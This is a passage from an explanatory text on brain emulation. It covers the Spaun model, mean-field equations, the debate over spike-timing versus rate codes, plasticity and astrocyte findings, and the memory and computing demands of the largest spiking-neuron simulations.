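The best-known model of this kind is Spaun, which has 2.5 million spiking neurons (Eliasmith et al., 2012, *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*). Stewart and Eliasmith (2014) report that it has 60 billion connections in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*. Spaun takes small images of handwritten or typed characters as input and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. The letter A followed by a number selects which of eight tasks it performs.

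| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | redraw a digit in the same handwriting | keeps features of the original style |
| Recognition | write the digit in its own handwriting | 94% correct (people: about 98%) |
| Reward learning | find the best-paying of three options | adjusts when the rewards change |
| List memory | repeat a list of digits | best on the first and last items, as people are |
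| Counting | count up a given number of steps | matches human reaction times |
| Questions | say which digit is in a position, or where a digit is | gives a new prediction to test on people |
| Pattern completion | infer a rule from examples and apply it | solves the task |
| Reasoning | complete number patterns like those in an intelligence test | 88% after adjustment (people: 89%) |

Spaun uses the same circuits for all eight tasks and can switch between the tasks in any order. Eliasmith and colleagues contrast this with earlier simulations of a billion or more neurons, which nobody had connected to a range of specific behaviours.

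Much of this ability came from the designers, who specified how Spaun stores a list (by binding each digit to its position), which concepts it has, and how information moves between its parts during each task. Connection weights change only in the reward-learning task. In the reasoning task, Spaun works out the rule behind each new problem and holds it in the activity of its neurons, but the designers built in the circuits for comparing items and extracting a rule. Spaun can't learn a completely new task or move its eyes, and it has few concepts beyond the digits 0 to 9. In the talk *How to build a brain*, Eliasmith describes a later version with 6.3 million neurons that can adapt to changes in how its arm moves.

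Spaun is good evidence that spiking neurons can produce varied, coordinated behaviour through population codes. It is much weaker evidence that the brain does these tasks the same way, because the framework could have implemented other solutions.

### Mean-field models

Spaun simulates every spike of every neuron. A mean-field model replaces a whole population with a few averaged variables. Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan published one of the earliest in 1972. If E is the average activity of the excitatory neurons and I that of the inhibitory ones, then

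τ dE/dt = −E + S(w_EE E − w_EI I + P),

with a similar equation for I. P is input from outside, the w terms are connection strengths, and S is an S-shaped curve that converts total input into activity. A rise in E excites the inhibitory population, which pushes E back down. Depending on the strengths, the two populations can settle, oscillate or switch between a quiet state and an active one.

Wilson and Cowan chose their equations to describe populations in general, while later modellers derived theirs from particular models of spiking neurons. Bossard and colleagues explain that one such derivation is exact, so that two equations, for the average firing rate and the average voltage, fully describe a spiking network. This holds only if the network is infinitely large, every neuron connects to every other, and the neurons' excitability follows one particular distribution.

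Mean-field models can need far less computation than spiking models. One that Bossard and colleagues review covers 68 brain regions with three variables each (excitatory activity, inhibitory activity and adaptation), or 204 in all. The spiking model of one human hemisphere from the previous section needs about 200 core-hours to produce ten seconds of activity. Researchers can run a mean-field model repeatedly with different settings, find the points where its behaviour changes, and fit it to one person's brain scans. Researchers made the 68-region model switch between activity resembling wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep by changing how quickly synaptic currents fade and how strongly cells adapt. The advantage shrinks for small circuits, where a network of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons can need little more computation than an elaborate mean-field model.

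A mean-field model can't show which neurons fired, when each spike occurred or what happened in the dendrites. Most derivations also assume that the neurons within a population are alike and fire irregularly without much synchrony. The simplest versions also ignore fluctuations, which can make even their predictions of average activity wrong. Suppose a population fires at 20 spikes a second half the time and is silent the other half, and its target responds only to rates above 15. The target is active half the time, but a model that uses only the average rate of 10 predicts that it never responds.

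Specialists can make related mistakes. Bossard and colleagues found that a published set of equations wrongly used the value of a curved function at the average activity instead of the function's average over the whole range of activity. Correcting this changed the predicted size of the fluctuations, but not the form of the equation for the average.

### Where timing matters and where rates suffice

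The clearest evidence that precise spike timing carries information comes from the control of fast muscles. In *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area*, Tang, Sober and colleagues (2014) recorded from a brain area that controls song in Bengalese finches. Spike patterns there carried far more information about the song than spike counts did, as Robinson (2014) reports in *For Motor Outputs, as for Sensory Inputs, Spike Timing Carries More Information*. A songbird's vocal muscles can reach peak force in less than 4 ms, so they don't smooth out small differences in timing as the muscles in Adrian's account do.

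Stimulation experiments provide stronger evidence that spike timing has causal effects than correlations between spike patterns and song do. Holmes, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Songbird Respiration is Controlled by Multispike Patterns at Millisecond Temporal Resolution*, applied precisely timed electrical pulses to birds' breathing muscles. Moving a single pulse by 2 ms changed the resulting air pressure. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* (2023) found that spike timing was precise to within 0.8 to 2 ms in all ten hawk moth flight muscles studied. Sober, Sponberg and colleagues (2018), in *Millisecond Spike Timing Codes for Motor Control*, conclude that traditional rate-based theories of movement need revision.

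The evidence from the cortex is more mixed. In the auditory cortex of mice, *Parvalbumin neurons enhance temporal coding and reduce cortical noise* (2023) found that the total number of spikes during a sound was almost useless for telling sounds apart, while measures sensitive to timing did well. But one of the successful measures tracked rapid changes in firing rate, so a rate code with short enough time windows could carry much of the same information.

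Bagur, Bourg and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning*, tested what mice can learn from activity in the auditory cortex. They activated neurons there directly with light and rewarded mice for responding to one pattern but not another. Some pairs of patterns differed in firing rate or in which neurons fired. In other pairs, each neuron had nearly the same average rate in both patterns, and only the timing differed, either in how fast the rhythm was or in which of two regions was activated first.

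Mice reached 70 per cent accuracy in roughly 70 trials when the firing rates differed and roughly 700 when the active neurons differed, though individual mice varied widely. None learned either timing task in 2,500 trials. With up to 6,000 trials, two of seven mice reached about 60 per cent accuracy at distinguishing the order in which the two regions were activated, where guessing gives 50 per cent. This is strong evidence against a timing code that the rest of the brain can easily learn to use, but only for timing differences of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. It doesn't rule out a role for millisecond timing within the cortex.

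Other experiments show that changes in firing rate can be enough to alter perception or control movement. In *Direct contribution of the sensory cortex to the judgment of stimulus duration* (2024), researchers used light to raise firing rates in the touch area of rats' brains, and the rats judged vibrations to be stronger. The University of Washington's *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices*, a set of lecture slides, describes a 2002 experiment in which a computer used the population vector of about 18 cells to control movement in a virtual space as the subject watched. The cells' firing rates were enough for that task, but the computer decoded them, so the result doesn't show how the spinal cord and muscles respond to the same cells.

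### What the dispute is over

Bagur and colleagues could easily tell the timing patterns apart by analysing their recordings, but the mice couldn't learn to. Information can therefore be present in a brain area without being much use to the animal. Brette argues that the debate about codes has suffered from ignoring the difference between information that is present and information the brain can use. Blood oxygen in the visual cortex varies with the angle of a bar on a screen, but nobody concludes that the brain computes with blood oxygen. He thinks researchers should ask which quantity helps cause what the neurons do next.

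Because rates are averages of spikes, the question is whether a modeller can predict future rates from present rates alone, without knowing the individual spikes. Brette suggests a thought experiment in which a neuron fires only when two inputs arrive together. In every trial, both inputs fire once at the same moment, but that moment differs from trial to trial. If the first input's spikes from one trial are then paired with the second input's spikes from another, each input's average rate at each moment, taken over all the trials, stays the same, but the spikes no longer coincide and the neuron stays silent. Its response therefore depends on the relative timing of the two inputs' spikes, which the rates leave out.

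The missing detail can be very small. By the pooling formula, the variance of the sum of N inputs is Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ], so with 1,000 inputs a correlation of just 0.001 nearly doubles it. Neurons in a balanced network fire when their input fluctuates, so this increase can change their firing rate. Brette points out that correlations this small are very hard to measure. He adds that mathematicians have derived rate models from spiking ones mostly for sparse random networks with plenty of independent noise, which real cortical circuits don't closely resemble.

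Brette concludes that the rate-based view has "virtually no empirical or theoretical support" and that its defenders carry the burden of proof. His argument shows that a rate model needs justification, but his conclusion goes too far. Averaging over spikes has a clear physical basis in slow muscles, for example, and later experiments by Bagur and colleagues support rates over slow timing in a cortical task. A different objection, from the online neuroscience and machine learning course neuro4ml, is that nobody has shown spiking networks outperforming non-spiking ones, as we would expect if spike times were so useful. As with dendrites, this objection matters more to someone building a general intelligence than to someone emulating a brain.

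### Testing what an average leaves out

An experimenter can test whether a population-level model omits something a behaviour depends on by changing only what the model doesn't represent and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For a rate model with a 20 ms time step, this means keeping each neuron's spike count the same in every 20 ms window while scrambling the spike times within the window. If the animal then behaves differently, the model is too coarse. Repeating the test with shorter windows would show how short the time step has to be.

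*Multiple-Color Optical Activation, Silencing, and Desynchronization of Neural Activity* (2007) demonstrated part of the necessary technique by using random flashes of yellow and blue light to disrupt the spike timing of seven neurons without changing their firing rates. But these neurons were responding to an injected current, and scrambling spike timing across a whole population in a behaving animal is much harder. If behaviour stayed the same after the scrambling, that result would apply only to the task tested. Spivak, Someck and colleagues (2024), in *Wired together, change together*, found that precise spike timing across a group of cells in the mouse hippocampus affected how well signals passed between them afterwards. A rate model could therefore predict an animal's current behaviour correctly but miss a change in the circuit that affects its later behaviour.

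Some of the experiments above come close to this test. Moving one pulse by 2 ms changed a bird's breathing pressure even though the number of pulses stayed the same, so a model that only counted spikes in 20 ms windows would usually miss the effect. The mice learned to distinguish region A from region B, although both patterns produced similar overall activity in the auditory cortex. A mean-field model with a single average for the whole area could not explain how the mice told them apart. Dividing the area into several populations would solve that problem without simulating individual spikes.

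## Learning, chemical signals and non-neuronal cells

Most large simulations can't learn because the modeller fixes every synaptic weight before the run. Most also leave out neuromodulators and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues say the importance of these features is still poorly understood. A simulation may not need to model a process in detail even if that process affects behaviour. For example, body temperature affects behaviour, but a modeller can usually represent it with a constant.

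### What a model with frozen weights can do

A model with frozen weights still contains the results of earlier learning. If the weights were accurate copies of an animal's, the model could in principle recognise what the animal recognised and use the animal's skills. It can also hold new information briefly in the activity of its neurons. Spaun, for example, can repeat a list of digits it has just seen without changing any weights. The list is lost when that activity dies away, and practice would not improve the model's performance at the task.

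The nearest human case to a frozen emulation is Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed large parts of both hippocampi in 1953. He could hold a conversation but could not form lasting memories of new events. A frozen emulation would be more impaired, because Molaison could still learn new movements with practice.

Frozen weights cause little error in a simulation of one second of vision, because few lasting changes happen that fast. Over a day, the original brain would form memories that the model lacks, and the two would become increasingly different.

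### Plasticity from milliseconds to weeks

The fastest changes in synaptic strength last from tens of milliseconds to a few seconds. In short-term depression, a synapse weakens because it has used up some of its transmitter. In short-term facilitation, it strengthens because calcium left over from one spike makes release more likely at the next. Suppose each spike releases half of the available transmitter, and the supply recovers with a time constant of 800 ms. If a second spike arrives 50 ms after the first, the supply has recovered only to 1 − 0.5e^(−50/800), or 53 per cent. The second response is therefore about half the size of the first, whereas a model with a fixed synaptic weight would make them equal.

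Long-term strengthening and weakening of synapses develop over minutes and can last for hours or much longer. In *Calcium and Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Inglebert and Debanne (2021) describe the usual account, in which a large inflow of calcium into the receiving cell activates enzymes that strengthen the synapse, partly by adding receptors, while a smaller inflow activates enzymes that weaken it. They add that some experiments don't fit this account, because the same rise in calcium can lead to either result.

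Long-term plasticity may also change a synapse's short-term behaviour. *On the Relation between Bursts and Dynamic Synapse Properties* discusses evidence that it alters the share of transmitter that each spike releases. If that share rises from 25 to 50 per cent in the example above, the first response doubles but the second grows by only 39 per cent, so a single weight cannot represent both changes.

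Over days to weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, which changes which entries in a connectome table are zero. A learning rule that only adjusts existing weights can't add a connection, so the modeller would also need to know which neurons lie close enough together to form one.

### Learning rules based on spike timing

The best-known rule for long-term change is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, it may have helped to cause the spike, and the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. Modellers usually describe this with two exponential curves, as *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* does. With Δt as the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's,

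Δw = ηA₊e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −ηA₋e^(−|Δt|/τ₋) if Δt < 0.

A₊ and A₋ set the size of the changes, τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the spikes must be, and η is a small step size. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* uses A₊ = 1.20, A₋ = 0.80, τ₊ = 16 ms, τ₋ = 25 ms and η = 0.005. If the sending neuron fires 10 ms before the receiving one, the weight rises by 0.005 × 1.20 × e^(−10/16), or about 0.0032. If it fires 10 ms after, the weight falls by about 0.0027.

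With these values, unrelated spikes slightly weaken a synapse on average, because the area under the weakening curve (0.80 × 25 = 20) is a little larger than the area under the strengthening curve (1.20 × 16 = 19.2). A synapse grows stronger only if its input tends to arrive before the receiving cell spikes. The rule does not account for how fast the neurons fire, so some modellers use a three-spike version, in which recent spikes in the receiving cell increase the strengthening.

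A rule that works over tens of milliseconds can't by itself connect an action with a reward that comes seconds later. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, review a solution called a three-factor rule. Activity in the sending and receiving neurons (the first two factors) leaves a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The weight changes only if a third factor arrives before the trace fades. This could be a neuromodulator that signals reward, punishment, surprise or novelty. *Neuro-Vesicles* (2025) writes the rule in essentially this form:

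τ_e de/dt = −e + F(sending spikes, receiving spikes)

dw/dt ∝ e(t) m(t),

where e is the trace, F is a spike-timing rule like the one above, and m is the level of the neuromodulator. Suppose that the 10 ms pairing sets the trace to 0.0032 and that the trace decays with a time constant of one second. When a brief burst of dopamine arrives two seconds later, 13.5 per cent of the trace remains. A burst of unit strength then raises the weight by about 0.0004, and without dopamine the weight doesn't change. Many models use a single value of m for the whole network, which treats every synapse as if it received the same dose.

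Three-factor rules don't cover all learning either. Some cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place, and events seconds apart can cause them to start doing so. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* cites evidence that this learning is inconsistent with any three-factor rule that requires the sending and receiving neurons to be active together. Its model uses a trace that depends only on the sending neuron, plus a separate instructive signal. A modeller may therefore need to give different cells different learning rules as well as different parameters.

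### From laboratory tissue to a behaving animal

Researchers have measured most of these rules in slices of brain tissue or in cultured neurons, usually in a fluid with more calcium than a living brain has. Inglebert and Debanne put the natural level in young rodents at 1.3 to 1.8 millimolar (mM), while most experiments have used 2 to 3 mM. They describe tests of a much-studied connection in the hippocampus, in which the experimenters paired spikes about once every three seconds, 100 to 150 times:

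| Calcium level | Sending neuron fires first | Receiving neuron fires first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mM | strengthens | weakens |
| 1.8 mM | weakens | weakens |
| 1.3 mM | no change | no change |

The standard rule appeared at the unnatural calcium level, but at natural levels it appeared only when the experimenters paired spikes 5 to 10 times a second or made the receiving neuron fire three or four spikes each time. The rule may therefore hold in a living brain during intense activity but not during sparse firing. *A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* likewise found that simulated neocortical synapses at 1.2 mM calcium strengthened only with firing at 30 spikes a second or more.

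Slices differ from living brains in more than calcium. Most come from young animals, and some forms of synaptic weakening seem harder to produce in older ones. Slices also lack the normal supply of neuromodulators, and activating one type of dopamine receptor can turn weakening into strengthening at the same hippocampal connection. Most tests in living animals have used anaesthesia, which Inglebert and Debanne suggest may also suppress neuromodulation. A simulation that applied the standard rule to every pair of spikes would probably change many synapses that would stay the same in the animal.

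The most useful evidence would come from following the same synapses while an animal learns. Electron microscopy can't provide this because researchers have to preserve and slice the brain first, so they can measure each synapse only once. If a synapse has a weight of 0.6, that weight might have risen from 0.5 or fallen from 0.8, and the two changes imply different learning rules. Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but brains differ before training begins. With light microscopes, they can image some synapses in a living animal repeatedly for weeks, though only in small regions.

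### Signals outside the synapses

Neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) and other neuromodulators can drift through the surrounding fluid to cells that share no synapse with the one that released them, so a connectome doesn't show these routes.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head. They used light to activate one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, while recording calcium activity across the head. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs in the head. Under a strict statistical test, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second in 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent of those measured. These are effective connections, which can run through several intermediate neurons.

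The researchers then simulated the same experiment with weights taken from the connectome. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger real ones, but the predicted sizes fitted so badly that guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. When the researchers instead used the best-fitting strength and sign for each existing connection, the fit improved but remained poor.

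To test whether signals outside the synapses were part of the problem, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides and some neuromodulators. The wiring diagram predicted activity better in these worms, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, a response present in normal worms was reliably absent in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the synapses. They make up only 4 per cent of the 1,310 connected pairs, but the test would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses. Some of these signals took effect in less than a second, so they aren't all slow background changes.

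This is strong evidence that signals outside the synapses affect neural activity, but weaker evidence that a simulation has to include each peptide. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation directly from the measured responses, which already included the effects of peptides. It had no peptides or receptors in it, but it predicted patterns in the worms' spontaneous activity better than the connectome model did.

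That shortcut may not work in other conditions. The responses varied between trials and animals, and they came from immobilised worms of an engineered strain that crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed. Peptides may also matter less for fast signalling in large brains, where they have further to travel. Modellers still often leave these signals out, even for the worm. For example, the simulations in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) don't include them.

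### What astrocytes contribute

The brain's main non-neuronal cells are glia. They include microglia, which are immune cells; oligodendrocytes, which insulate axons; and astrocytes, whose fine branches wrap around synapses. *Dysregulation of Astrocytic ATP/Adenosine Release in the Hippocampus* describes how astrocytes supply the raw material for new transmitter and clear away potassium and glutamate after neurons fire. Most simulations include these functions only implicitly, by assuming that synapses never run out of raw material and that stray transmitter never builds up.

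Astrocytes don't fire spikes, but their internal calcium level rises and falls, and they can release chemicals that act on neurons. Recent experiments show that this signalling can change behaviour within seconds. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming didn't move them forward. The fish struggled harder at first, then stopped swimming for tens of seconds. Neurons that release norepinephrine drove both phases, but the stopping phase depended on astrocyte-like cells. These cells released ATP, which enzymes outside the cells converted to adenosine, and the adenosine activated neurons that suppress swimming. Reducing calcium signals only in these astrocyte-like cells shortened the pauses.

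*Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (Lefton et al., 2025) found that norepinephrine weakens synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus by acting on astrocytes. Deleting one of its receptors from astrocytes stopped the effect, but deleting the same receptor from neurons did not. A model that applied norepinephrine directly to neurons could still produce the right amount of weakening, but it would leave out the astrocytes that cause it.

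In *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained mice to associate a tone with a shock. Disrupting calcium signals in astrocytes of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, made the mice freeze less when they heard the tone again, but disrupting them around the time of the original training had no effect. Overall neuronal activity in the amygdala hardly changed, but fewer neurons had acquired a response to the tone. A model that matched only the region's average activity would therefore miss the effect.

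*The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues, 2025) reports that some astrocytes help preserve a fear memory after a mouse recalls it. A frightening experience made amygdala astrocytes produce more norepinephrine receptors over the following day. When the mouse then recalled the experience, a small subset of these astrocytes responded strongly. Suppressing signals in that subset left the first recall intact but weakened the next one. Dewa and colleagues conclude that the astrocytes probably don't store the memory itself, and compare the astrocytes' role to an eligibility trace that lasts for days.

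These experiments show that astrocytes affect behaviour, but none compared simulations with and without astrocytes. Modellers also lack a general rule for what an astrocyte does. In fruit fly larvae, astrocytes with raised calcium made certain neurons more active, whereas earlier studies had found that astrocytes inhibit neurons, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*.

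### Replacing slow processes with fixed parameters

Modellers can justify leaving out a slow process by arguing that the parameters already include its effects. If norepinephrine stays constant during a ten-second simulation and doubles the strength of certain synapses, doubling their weights in advance gives the same result. The 68-region mean-field model similarly switches between waking and sleeping activity without simulating the chemistry that causes the change in a brain.

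The argument holds only if the process stays nearly constant during the run. It fails if the simulated activity would itself change the process, as in the zebrafish that gave up swimming. One set of parameters could describe the struggling fish and another the passive fish, but neither would make the model switch from struggling to passivity when swimming stopped working. A model without adenosine also couldn't predict that caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, makes the fish less likely to give up.

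A model can also look accurate because it hasn't been tested under conditions that would reveal its errors. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, destroying a group of norepinephrine neurons in zebrafish almost eliminated the effects of low oxygen on fast brain activity, but changed activity at normal oxygen levels much less. A modeller with recordings only at normal oxygen levels might conclude that these neurons could be left out.

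| Process | Possible replacement | When the replacement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term plasticity | average weight at a typical firing rate | firing comes in bursts or changes rate |
| Long-term plasticity | frozen weights | the model has to learn |
| Growth and loss of synapses | fixed connectome | the run covers days or weeks |
| Neuromodulators | separate parameters for each brain state | activity in the model should trigger the change of state |
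| Neuropeptides | measured responses between pairs of neurons | the animal's state changes, or a drug blocks a receptor |
| Astrocytes | constant conditions around each synapse | astrocytes respond to activity during the run |

Including a process doesn't have to mean simulating its molecules. For the zebrafish, a modeller could try a single extra variable a that follows the norepinephrine level N with a delay:

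τ_a da/dt = −a + N(t).

If N jumps from 0 to 1 when swimming stops working, τ_a is 10 seconds, and the threshold for giving up is a = 0.5, the fish gives up after 10 × ln 2, or about 7 seconds. These values are illustrative. An equation like this would take almost no computing time. Modeling the fear memories that Dewa and colleagues studied would take more, because only some astrocytes respond and they must retain a change for at least a day. The model would need a separate variable for each astrocyte and a rule for which ones an experience affects.

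## Running a brain-sized model: memory, computation and the largest simulations

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, although one second of activity took 50 days to compute. Synapses are harder to simulate than neurons because each cortical neuron has thousands of them, and the computer has to find the right ones each time a neuron fires.

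### The simulation loop

A spiking simulation advances in small time steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds. In each step, the computer does three things:

1. It updates the voltage of every neuron and checks which ones have reached the threshold.
2. It sends news of each spike to every processor that holds a receiving neuron.
3. Those processors look up the synapses involved and add each weight to the input of its target, after the right delay.

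Updating the neurons is mostly arithmetic, which modern computers do very well. Each leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so 86 billion of them need at most about 3.4 quadrillion operations per simulated second. The American supercomputer El Capitan, which Zanichelli and colleagues rate at 1.74 quintillion operations a second, could in theory do that in two milliseconds.

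Delivering the spikes is much slower, because it requires a lot of reading and very little calculation. Suppose a model has 100 trillion synapses, its neurons fire once a second on average, and the computer stores 16 bytes for each synapse. Every simulated second then requires 100 trillion deliveries, each of which reads 16 bytes to do one addition. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent run, on a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine. Each of its nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine) can do about 120 trillion operations a second but can read only about 8 trillion bytes a second from its fastest memory. A node could therefore do about 240 operations in the time it takes to read one synapse. The run averaged 24.4 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of what its nodes could theoretically do.

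Processors can also overwrite each other's results. If one processor adds 1 to a neuron's input of 5 while another adds 2, both may read 5, and the one that finishes last will store 6 or 7 instead of 8. Programs usually prevent this by making one processor wait. CerebroSim avoids the wait by having a single thread (one stream of instructions) handle all the inputs to a given neuron.

Sending spikes between nodes causes another delay. In CerebroSim, the average message is only 357 bytes long, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4 per cent of a link's capacity, so the program bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the time that spikes take to travel along an axon. This delay averages about 76 time steps in the model, so the computer can often send a spike in the background while it calculates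 the steps in between. These methods made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software.

*On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) describes the Fudan team's different way of reducing traffic. Graphics processors (GPUs) in the same group exchanged spikes directly, while spikes for other groups went through a bridge. If 14,000 GPUs all communicated directly, there would be 98 million pairs, but dividing them into 100 groups of 140, with one bridge per group, would reduce that to fewer than a million. The simulation still ran up to 120 times slower than real time, mainly because GPUs spent so long waiting for data from one another, according to Schons.

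Faster processors alone won't solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has roughly tripled, while memory speed has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates would make arithmetic 59,000 times faster, memory 110 times faster and the links 29 times faster.

### Storing synapses or regenerating them

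A synapse might need 8 bytes to identify its target, 4 for its weight, and 4 for its delay and type. At 16 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take up 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. Even at 100 bytes each, 86 billion neurons add only 8.6 terabytes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* assumes 170 trillion synapses at about 100 bits each, which comes to roughly 2 petabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so the largest computers can now hold a human-sized network of simple synapses. Synapses that learn need more memory, because the computer must also record recent activity at each one.

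Modellers can avoid storing synapses if the wiring is random. A pseudo-random number generator is a program that always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same starting value, or seed. When a neuron fires, the computer can work out its targets, weights and delays from that neuron's seed, deliver the spike, and discard the synapse data. The same seed gives the same synapses the next time the neuron fires. Izhikevich used this approach in 2005 for a network that would have taken about 10,000 terabytes to store.

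The multi-area model of macaque visual cortex has 24.2 billion synapses, which would take up 387 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. In 2018, one rack of an IBM supercomputer needed about 12 minutes to simulate a second of the model's activity, according to the University of Sussex. James Knight and Thomas Nowotny later ran the model on a single GPU by regenerating its synapses instead of storing them, which took around eight minutes per simulated second. Golosio and colleagues stored the network across 32 GPUs and needed only about 15 seconds. Regeneration therefore lets a small computer run a large model, but a computer with enough memory and more processors can be much faster.

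In CerebroSim, regenerating synapses instead of storing them and using a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8 per cent of the original. Feng and colleagues measured this on 144 nodes, in a test covering less than 1 per cent of the brain's regions. They don't say whether the full run stored its synapses or regenerated them.

This method works only if the synapses come from a formula and never change. A seed can't reproduce the connections in a mapped connectome or weights that have changed through learning, so the computer has to store them. Storing just a 4-byte weight for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 400 terabytes. An emulation with real wiring and lasting memories would therefore need far more computer memory than a random network of the same size.

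### The largest runs and the dispute over IBM's "cat"

Izhikevich's 2005 network represented the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. It used his own two-variable neuron model and produced rhythms like some seen in real brains. Its main purpose was to show that a simulation of this size was possible.

In 2009 IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more of each than a cat's cortex has. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described it in the conference paper *The cat is out of the bag*. The model used point neurons and synapses whose strength could change with learning, with wiring based on statistics from the visual cortex of cats. It ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

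Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model rat cortex in detail. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected that the model's neurons were points without dendrites or realistic ion channels, and that anyone with a big enough computer could connect a billion of them. He considered the result less complex than an ant's brain.

Markram was right that a network with as many neurons as a cat's cortex is not a cat's brain, and IBM's network did nothing that a cat does. But more detailed neurons would not have corrected the wiring, which also came from statistics. Blue Brain's later model, with 4.2 million multi-compartment neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, had the same problem. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the team had to infer the connections from where computer-generated branches passed close to each other.

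IBM's next record simulation was further from biology. In 2012, its Compass program simulated 530 billion neurons, six times as many as a human brain has, and 137 trillion synapses. The simulation followed a design for the TrueNorth chip, in which each core has 256 neurons and 256 input lines. The synapse total includes all 65,536 places in each core where a line could connect to a neuron, whether or not the connection is switched on. IBM said this wasn't a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

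In 2013, Japanese and German researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion randomly connected neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses. They were testing the software and the machine rather than a theory of the brain. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.

Among more recent projects, the Fudan team simulated the whole human brain with simple neurons, while Rin Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) used multi-compartment neurons to simulate the mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (Dueweke, 2025) describes a network of almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions. The simulation ran on 145,728 nodes, with roughly 60 neurons per node, compared with about 4.7 million for CerebroSim. LineShine's nodes are much more powerful, but most of the difference comes from the detail in each neuron.

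Golosio and colleagues, some of them at Jülich in Germany, projected that their software could run 20 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Their benchmark runs used up to 1,024 GPUs on a different machine, corresponding to about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. They estimated the memory and set-up time for larger networks by building only a few processors' share of each network, without simulating any activity.

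| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Long-term plasticity | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | almost 10,000 | Izhikevich | statistical rules | none | 4.3 million |
| IBM "cat", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 5,500 | simple point neurons | statistics from cat cortex | spike timing | hundreds |
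| IBM Compass, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 256 | variant of LIF | links between macaque brain regions | none | about 1,500 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 6,000 | LIF | random | spike timing | 2,400 |
| Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | LIF | human brain scans | none | up to 120 |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 | multi-compartment | statistics from mouse data | none | – |
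| JUPITER, projected in 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 5,000 | LIF | random | – | not run |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | LIF | human brain scans | none | unknown |

### Why average synapses per neuron can mislead

Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which are tiny and have about four excitatory inputs each. A neuron in the neocortex has roughly 7,000 synapses. Dividing the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses by all 86 billion neurons in the brain gives an average of 1,900, which is far too high for a granule cell and too low for a typical cortical neuron.

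A low average number of synapses per neuron can be realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of the human cerebellum, run on the K computer, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. That is only 79 synapses per neuron, far too few for the cortex but reasonable for a structure whose neurons are almost all granule cells.

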